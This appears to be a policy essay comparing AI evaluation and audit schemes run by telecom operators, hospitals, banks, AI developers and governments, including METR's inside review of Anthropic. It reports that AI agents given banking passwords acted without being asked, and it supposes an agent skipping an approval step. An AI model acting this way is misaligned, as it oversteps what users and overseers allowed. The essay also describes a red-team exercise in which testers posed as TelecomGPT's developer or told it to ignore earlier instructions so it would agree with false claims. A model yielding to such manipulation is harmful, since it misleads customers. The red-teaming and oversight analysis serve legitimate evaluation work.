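GSMA, the operators' association behind the NESAS security audits, began benchmarking AI models in February 2025 with its Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks. In the launch announcement, GSMA (2025) promised a framework for capability, energy efficiency and safety. The initial supporters were four operators (Deutsche Telekom, LG Uplus, SK Telecom and Turkcell), the equipment maker Huawei, Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, which hosts the results.

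The first version tested only capability. A technical introduction, GSMA (2025), lists its four sets of questions, which cover general telecom knowledge, classification of 3GPP's technical documents, mathematics and logic. GPT-4 scored about 75% on telecom knowledge but only 39% on the 3GPP documents. GPT-4 was already nearly two years old, so these scores can't be used to judge current models. The choice of tests does show that operators first wanted to know whether a model could do the work.

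GSMA planned to add safety tests later, covering false statements to customers, compliance with telecom rules and agreement with the industry's safety and ethical standards. An operator needs separate results for safety and technical ability, because a model that knows every 3GPP specification might still give a stranger a subscriber's location, and one that refuses such requests may be useless at repairing a network. Safety and technical ability overlap only where ignorance is dangerous, for instance if an engineer sets up a live network using a frequency that the model got wrong.

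GSMA ran something closer to a safety test at its 2025 trade show in Barcelona. About 40 developers, regulators, executives and other experts tried to make TelecomGPT, a model from Khalifa University, agree with false statements, such as that 6G was already on sale. Bariah's *Building Trust in Telecom AI* reports that they succeeded in multiple cases. Some participants claimed to be the model's developer or told it to ignore its earlier instructions. Others phrased a false claim in real technical terms.

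Bariah works at the university that made TelecomGPT, and the university deserves credit for publishing the model's weaknesses. The exercise was small, though, with 25 prompts about misinformation. Bariah breaks down the successful attacks by type but doesn't say how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate to compare with another model's. Bariah recommends repeating such exercises every quarter and working towards standard tests, which would make comparison possible.

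In 2026 GSMA launched a larger programme, Open Telco AI. RCR Wireless' *GSMA launches Open Telco AI initiative for telco-grade AI at MWC 2026* (2026) describes a public leaderboard that ranks models on seven benchmarks, with more planned. The founding partners are AT&T, which contributes models, data and evaluation methods, and the chip maker AMD, which supplies computing power. Google Cloud and IBM, both of which sell AI services to operators, are among the supporters.

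Supplier participation helps because evaluations need expensive hardware, which AMD can provide. But AT&T is supplying some of the models and some of the means of judging them, and Khalifa University has helped with the benchmarks while building its own telecom models. RCR Wireless mentions no safeguard like the double majority in handset certification. These overlapping roles matter little while the leaderboard is a research tool, but would become a serious problem if operators started using it to decide what to buy.

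Johan Ottosson, a strategy executive at the network company Arelion, told RCR Wireless that similar telecom federations had been launched before and had fallen apart. He advised the new one to start small and standardise later. GSMA is roughly following that approach. So far, a developer that gets a low score risks only some embarrassment and perhaps a lost sale.

### Hospitals: from laboratories to playbooks

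The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, once planned a scheme much closer to handset certification. Its members include hospital systems that deploy AI and technology companies that sell it. In 2024 it was preparing to certify a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI products for hospitals and developers. Its draft rules drew on ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used by laboratories that test phones, and required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

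Critics, including some Republican members of Congress, said the plan favoured CHAI's largest members. Leading academic hospitals, some of which also develop AI products, were likely to run laboratories, and companies such as Microsoft and Google belonged to the coalition. A start-up might have had to submit its product to a competitor for evaluation. CHAI replied that it did not want to be a regulator, that start-ups and smaller health systems were also members, and that its rules would address conflicts of interest.

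The critics' concern was reasonable, because disclosure would not have stopped a laboratory from judging a rival harshly. But large hospitals hold most of the patient records and clinical expertise that such tests need, so a network without them would have been less competent, though more independent. CHAI could have let the hospitals supply data and advice while others made the assessments.

CHAI's work in 2026 has been less ambitious. In July it started an initiative to help public health agencies use generative AI for five purposes, such as translating public messages and predicting waves of drug use. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports that CHAI's leadership council would choose the participants and that the consulting firm Accenture would help write playbooks based on their experience. OpenAI and Anthropic donated 10 enterprise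 licences with up to 2,000 seats.

In August CHAI formed a group on cybersecurity, because models like Mythos had changed the threat to hospitals. According to PYMNTS's *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort Against Cyberattacks* (2026), the group planned to publish guidance by the end of the year, written by people in the sector. A small hospital that can't afford its own AI experts could benefit from such guidance quickly, perhaps more than from a laboratory network that took years to open.

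Still, a playbook is a guide to using a product, not a test that the product can fail. The public health initiative also relies on gifts from the developers whose models the agencies will try. Agencies that receive a product for free, and were chosen to show how to use it, are poorly placed to recommend against it, although two thousand seats are a trivial expense for OpenAI or Anthropic and the agencies may well report problems frankly.

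### Schemes with mixed membership

In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up with support from industry, ran a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 professional testing firms. They tested finished applications in their actual settings rather than the underlying models. Ready-made tests seldom fitted, so testers had to work out with the deployer's own specialists what a failure would look like. People also needed to check the automated graders.

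The pilot addresses the gap that SS7 exposed, because deployers had their own systems examined. But participation was voluntary, so a bank that expected an embarrassing result could stay out, and the pilot issued no certificates.

MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include developers, chip makers and universities, uses its AILuminate benchmark to test the models themselves and publishes their grades by name. The first full version, released in December 2024, used about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons capable of mass casualties. MLCommons keeps half the prompts secret.

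It also graded models without an agreed safety limit. Most of its five grades depend on how often a model gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference built from other models. A model that does about as well as the reference is "good", and only the top grade, "excellent", sets an absolute limit of fewer than one bad answer in 1,000. Buyers can use these grades to choose between models, but if models across the industry were unsafe, an unsafe model could still be "good". The prompts were also single questions, which reveal little about what an agent will do over several hours with access to a company's systems.

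AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for such agents. In 2026 the company and AICPA, the American accountants' association, announced a joint service. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a technology supplier's controls, such as those for security and privacy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the service includes quarterly technical tests of the agents.

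Companies already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, so purchasing departments would know how to use the result. Quarterly tests also suit a product that changes often, although a developer may replace the model under an agent more than once between tests. An insurer that certifies an agent stands to lose money if the agent then causes an insured loss. In theory, honest certification requires this kind of penalty, but here it applies only to losses that a policy covers, which excludes most of the harm from a weapon.

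Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so benefits from demand for it, but warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system, and that an evaluator shouldn't judge controls it helped to design. Both warnings apply to AIUC-1. Its certificate covers a particular agent and the company that sells it, and gives little information about the underlying frontier model.

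### The schemes compared

The table rates each scheme on the four tests of credibility.

| Scheme | Competence | Access | Independence | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's AI Deployer Council | No testing announced | None announced | No developers among its members, but it promotes AI | None |
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Strong on infrastructure, untried on models | None announced | Large companies chosen for their resources | None so far |
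| Banks' use of Mythos | Strong in cybersecurity | Early use of the model, on Anthropic's terms | Weak as a check on Anthropic, which chose and subsidised the users | None known |
| GSMA benchmarks and Open Telco AI | Strong on telecom knowledge, little on safety | Ordinary use of the models | Suppliers and model makers take part | A lower place on a leaderboard |
| Coalition for Health AI | Strong clinical knowledge | Donated licences for one project | Mixed membership, with gifts from developers | None from the playbooks |
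| AI Verify pilot | Specialist testers with the deployers' experts | The deployer's whole application | Outside testers, but volunteer deployers | None built in |
| AILuminate | Broad tests of chat answers | Ordinary use of the models | Developers belong to the consortium | A published grade |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Technical tests and audits of controls | The agent and its seller's records | Outside auditors, with an insurer setting the standard | Lost sales of the agent, with little direct effect on the developer |

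The schemes are weakest in the last column. Those with the best access to a product examine applications and agents, whose sellers are usually deployers. Those that examine frontier models get little more access than any paying customer. None is known to receive a developer's training records or internal incident reports.

Most of these bodies are less than two years old, and some are only months old. Their launches show that rival companies will join, that suppliers will lend money and equipment, and that a benchmark can go from announcement to published scores almost immediately. It is much less clear why they have reported no failures. They may be lenient, they may keep failures confidential, or they may not yet have reached the stage of giving verdicts. GSM's operators signed their memorandum in 1987 and had no approved phone until 1992, so it would be unfair to call the deployer groups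 failures for not having certified anything by December 2026.

The schemes offer an early check on economic theory's prediction that deployers would test for harm to themselves long before harm to outsiders. Operators began by testing models' telecom knowledge, and banks looked for vulnerabilities in their own software. The scheme that includes questions about weapons comes from a consortium in which developers play a large part. This pattern fits the prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people start with what they know how to test. A better check will come when the ACI publishes its safeguards.

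A stronger test of any of these groups would be how it handles a bad result for a product its members already use. If GSMA published a finding that a partner's model leaked customer data, and several operators then stopped using the model, that would be stronger evidence of credibility than another year of membership announcements.

### How much leverage deployers have

According to 2025 reports, businesses provided roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and 30% of OpenAI's. Those shares have probably changed, and both companies are courting large customers. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's May launch of ready-made agents for the world's largest banks. The older figures still give a rough idea of how much a consortium's power depends on which developer it is dealing with.

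Suppose that the 40 or so companies Dimon approached all joined, and that they supplied a tenth of each developer's business revenue. As in the earlier example, assume they could move half of this spending within a year and credibly threaten to move two-thirds of that half. They could withhold spending worth about 2.7% of Anthropic's revenue (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.67) and 1% of OpenAI's. If they supplied a quarter of business revenue, the figures would be 6.7% and 2.5%. A developer would make some concessions to keep that much business. It might agree to report incidents or pay for an evaluation, but would be unlikely to cancel a major model.

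A second rough check is to compare usage. More than 200,000 Bank of America employees use AI tools and together send over 400,000 prompts a day, according to Almazora, or about two each. At that rate, forty such companies would send about 112 million prompts a week. More than a billion people use AI directly, and if each sent only ten prompts a week, the companies' share of the total would be about 1%. This understates the companies' importance to developers, since many of those people pay nothing and a company's agents can use far more computing power than a chat does. But the estimate also assumes that all 40 companies are as big as Bank of America, and few are.

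Telecom operators once had considerable power over phone makers, but they seem to have little as buyers of AI. Eight European groups, including Vodafone, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, discussed the problem in Oslo in November 2025. GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI* reports that they think depending on opaque outside technology reduces an operator's control. They wanted continuing checks on suppliers as well as contracts, but no two of them governed AI in the same way. A supplier facing eight different sets of demands has some reason to welcome a common one, as phone manufacturers did. The Oslo meeting produced neither a common set of demands nor a joint threat to suppliers.

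Banks are in an even weaker bargaining position over security. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that in December Dimon compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". A bank that refuses to buy the best model for finding security holes leaves its own holes open, and attackers may have something nearly as good.

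Banks would have more options if cheaper models could do the same job. The security firm Aisle gave small open-weight models, which anyone can download, the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and found that they "recovered much of the same analysis", according to American Banker. This is encouraging for buyers, though analysing a known flaw is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code. For ordinary office work, switching may be less disruptive than developers hope. In a survey that Almazora cites, only 11% of banks said they could measure their cost savings from AI today, and managers can give up a product more easily if they can't show what it saves.

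The government's influence over developers was easier to see. FStech reports that Anthropic restored access to its models on 1 July after discussing the risks with officials and adding safeguards. No customer group is known to have obtained anything similar.

Banks do control access to customer accounts, which AI agents need, much as operators controlled access to their networks. In October, Mills reported that customers were giving agents their banking passwords, and that some agents appeared to have acted without being asked. JPMorgan and other banks took steps to block agents from accounts while they looked for safer ways to let them in. The banks said they had seen no effect on customers' money. Banks have a selfish reason to insist that agents behave well, because a customer whose agent makes a wrong transfer will call the bank. A joint test for agents that connect to bank accounts would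 resemble handset certification more closely than anything deployers have built so far.

It would also bring back the problem of mixed motives. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that banks should support agents whose access customers can grant, limit and revoke, and called it irresponsible to confuse these with cyberattacks. But banks also have a commercial reason to keep such agents out. One economist has warned that agents could start a bank run by moving households' cash into higher-interest accounts. A test that kept out dangerous agents might therefore also keep out agents good at finding customers better rates, just as the operators' eSIM standard made it harder to find a cheaper network.

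## The alternatives: evaluation led by AI developers and by states

Developers and governments had begun to set up their own checks while deployers were still forming coalitions. A deployer consortium is worthwhile only if it improves on what developers and governments would do without it.

### A standards authority run by developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, since top technical staff and large-scale testing are expensive. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates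 brokers in the United States.

The three companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then planned to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own by early 2027, but had not said how it would enforce anything.

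According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's reporting, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also run tests. Some thought the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too few resources for the job, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The authority would also decide which models count as "frontier". Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round.

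That last power worries smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, not whether AI needs them. Cohere has an obvious commercial interest in this dispute, but Hydrolevel had one too and was still right about the boiler code. Bill Gates made the simpler objection that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

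The plan still has merits. Common incident reports and accredited auditors would be useful, and developers know better than anyone what a serious incident looks like. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, so the realistic alternative in late 2026 may have been no common standard.

Even the choice of advisers shows how few experts there are. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject well, but if Barnes took the post, she would be advising the body that accredits METR and its competitors.

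### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a misleading model for a purely private body, because its strongest powers come from Congress. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a firm that trades securities with the public generally has to belong to a registered association of brokers, and for most firms FINRA is the only choice. A firm that FINRA expels can't carry on that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can suspend or revoke its registration.

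Some of its other powers depend on membership. FINRA can't issue subpoenas, but members have to hand over records when it asks, because they accepted its rules when they joined. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Firms that want to stay in business pay them anyway, because they would otherwise lose their membership.

Without a statute, the Standards Authority could write rules and ask its members for records, but a developer that objected to a request could resign and keep selling its models. The authority would also lack FINRA's protection from antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that some restrictions on selling mutual funds were immune from antitrust law, largely because the SEC closely supervised FINRA's predecessor. Three market leaders that jointly set terms for a smaller rival without agency supervision would be in roughly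 the same legal position as the steel-conduit makers.

Even with legal powers, FINRA could miss serious misconduct. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all examined Bernard Madoff's firm at various times, and none of them uncovered the fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. Federal oversight would therefore not have guaranteed that anyone found the worst problems. Its loss matters mainly because members can then leave without penalty and no agency can overrule them.

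### The White House accord

Five days after The Information described the plan, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. The later commitments name SpaceX in place of xAI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Financial companies have used similar layers for years. The accord imposes no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating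 ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

In early December the companies accepted deadlines. According to Stan, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies also aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably apply, and each company will write those standards itself.

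Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, objects that the accord does not say who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound despite Desai's commercial interest, because the accord would apparently allow a developer to pick a consultant that hopes for more of its business. The Gujarat trial suggests that such a consultant would be too lenient.

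### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic had already gone further with one evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they judge, which the accord does not mention. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

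On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to find and fix a model's faults. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount and employees' use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

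METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate was uncertain because Anthropic's own index of capabilities gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

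According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got the conclusion without that evidence. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable safety argument, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same thing, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

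The terms were still much better than the secrecy around the cipher GEA-1. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert opinion would be most useful on that evidence, but outside experts cannot give one because they cannot see it.

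Inside access revealed something no customer could have found. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, which METR also read, the company was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

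METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it judged that Anthropic's previous report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion. This was partly because the report relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and the survey had too small a sample, among other problems.

These criticisms are evidence against the assumption that an evaluator invited by a developer will always be lenient. METR had no fee to lose, but Anthropic can decide not to invite it again, and leniency would have been easier. However, one developer's willingness to invite evaluators is weak evidence about the others, since a developer with more to hide would be less likely to let in six outsiders.

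The effort was also small, at about half a person-year (two and a half people for eleven weeks) on one question about one company. By comparison, the Banbury centre employed 39 people to examine Huawei's equipment for one country.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research sets tighter limits in one respect. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee's warning about something that left no written record might never reach the public in any detail.

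Goodfire, another of the four assessors, had a different tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined. Its assignment is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but it is not an outside check.

### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independent audit" can therefore mean anything from a week of testing to months inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems with limited access, which was roughly the best existing practice. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checks that would work even if the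 company tried to deceive its auditors, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

METR's work at Anthropic had some features of level 2, since its staff read private reports and could compare them with internal data, but it fell far short of level 3. After an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

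The levels measure how thoroughly the auditors examined a company, not how safe the company is, so an excellent level 2 audit can still find serious safety problems. A buyer needs both the level and the findings, but companies would have a strong incentive to advertise only the level.

### What governments test and require

American officials also test models before release if the developers agree. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to an advanced model for 30 days before launch; earlier drafts asked for 90. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order also encourages developers to give certain operators of critical infrastructure the same access. Some deployers may therefore see new models a month early, which is earlier access than GSMA's members or CHAI's hospitals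 have obtained.

Thirty days is a short time to evaluate a new kind of model, and the evaluation windows could overlap. If Google kept up its autumn pace of four models in seven weeks, two or three of its models would be in evaluation windows at any given time, not counting other developers' models.

The government also keeps its methods secret. The order provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed test of skill at attacking power stations would be dangerous to publish. But the review framework was confidential too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asks the administration to release the framework and develop it openly. That seems reasonable, because a hospital would learn very little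 from the government's approval without knowing who decides and on what grounds, and officials could publish both without revealing any test questions.

U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. Every voluntary scheme has struggled with the question of who will ask for an audit, and Illinois solves this by requiring large developers to have one every year from 2028. But a mandatory audit can still be dishonest, as Gujarat's court-ordered audits showed. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, the credibility of the audits will depend largely on whether anyone repeats part of the work.

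The federal dispute is over who may be an evaluator. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this part was badly worded and promised to rewrite it.

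If evaluators needed a licence, officials could revoke it for leniency, and the forum-shopping models suggest that this threat is important when developers choose their own evaluators. But the field has only a handful of competent teams and no settled methods, so a strict licence written in 2026 might exclude METR and admit a large accounting firm with good paperwork. A provisional licence, with conflict-of-interest rules from the start and technical requirements added as methods mature, would reduce that risk.

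In 2024, before most of these schemes existed, Stein and colleagues proposed dividing evaluation between public bodies and private evaluators, partly according to the access required. Public bodies would take part in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, while private evaluators could handle tests that need only the model's answers, as well as audits of governance and security, under public oversight. They warned that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to do its part. Anthropic's redactions have since supported their point about sensitivity by showing how much a developer will withhold from the public even after inviting an evaluator in. But American practice has gone the other way, with private evaluators now working inside the developers' offices.

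### Developers, states and deployers compared

Developers are clearly ahead on competence, and much of what METR learned came from Anthropic's own data and staff. Government institutes have technical teams that can run serious tests, as their joint exercises showed, and security agencies know things about attackers that no company does. Deployers know their own work, so a hospital's pharmacists will spot a dangerous dosage that a model evaluator would miss, but few hospitals employ anyone who could interpret a training record.

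The evaluator with the most legal power to demand access does not necessarily get the most in practice. A state can compel access, but the US federal government had so far mostly asked for it. METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, may therefore have seen more of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 than a voluntary 30-day test of a finished model would reveal. Deployers see the model in real use, which neither developers nor officials can fully reproduce.

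Every potential sponsor has a conflict of interest. Developers would be judging themselves through the Standards Authority. Governments buy AI, want their own country's companies to succeed, and may prefer to keep a weakness secret, as some apparently did with mobile encryption in the 1990s. Deployers have built products on the models and may not want to hear that they should stop using them. Because these biases partly differ, a scheme that lets all three groups see the evidence would be harder to capture than one run by any of them alone.

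States can impose the strongest penalty because they can ban a product outright, as European governments could with unapproved phones before they gave up type approval. But they must first pass a law and then be willing to use it. The Standards Authority can threaten little more than embarrassment. A consortium of deployers could take away some revenue without an act of Congress, which is a weaker penalty than a ban but stronger than embarrassment.

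### What deployers could add to each

The Securities Exchange Act, the law behind FINRA, is a precedent for giving deployers a seat on the Standards Authority's board. It requires a brokers' association to have at least one director who represents investors and securities issuers and has no connection to a broker. Deployers are the nearest equivalent for AI. One seat would give them information but no power to block a weak rule on incident reports. They would have that power if rules needed separate majorities of developers and deployers, as in the Global Certification Forum. Such a board would also need members who represent neither group, because deployers such as banks and airlines can't be relied on to speak for people who never buy AI.

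Purchase conditions could close the gap Desai found in the accord. A bank could specify in its contract that an auditor counts as independent only if it owns no shares in the developer, did not design the controls it is judging, and agreed on its fee before starting. The contract could also require the auditor to tell customers what it could not examine and how far its conclusions depend on redacted evidence. Each bank can add these terms on its own, with less antitrust risk than a joint boycott. A developer that faced the same clause from many customers would probably meet it once for all of them.

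It would be a mistake for deployers to go further and promise to buy only from members of the Standards Authority while three developers control its admission rules. Such a promise would give expulsion some of the force that the law gives it in FINRA's case, but a similar promise by North American operators about PTCRB certificates helped to impose the eSIM lock. It would be safer to accept any developer whose auditor meets published criteria, whether or not the developer is a member.

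Deployers might be unusually well placed to reduce the problem of redaction. Anthropic withheld evidence because it could help rival developers, and deployers such as airlines are not rivals. Deployers could appoint a few experts with no ties to any developer to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. However, each additional reader gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The experts should therefore read the evidence on the developer's premises, as METR's staff did, and take no copies.

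Deployers would help governments most by reporting what goes wrong in use. Suppose a power company notices that an agent skipped an approval step. One such report looks like a glitch, but if two banks and a hospital report the same thing within a month, CAISI knows what to test for in the next model, and an auditor knows which training records to ask for. Companies will hesitate to describe their own failures, so the reports would have to be confidential, like the safety reports American pilots have sent to NASA since the 1970s. Infrastructure operators with early access could also run the tasks from those reports on each new model during its 30 days. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, which leaves deployers about a year to agree on a common reporting form.
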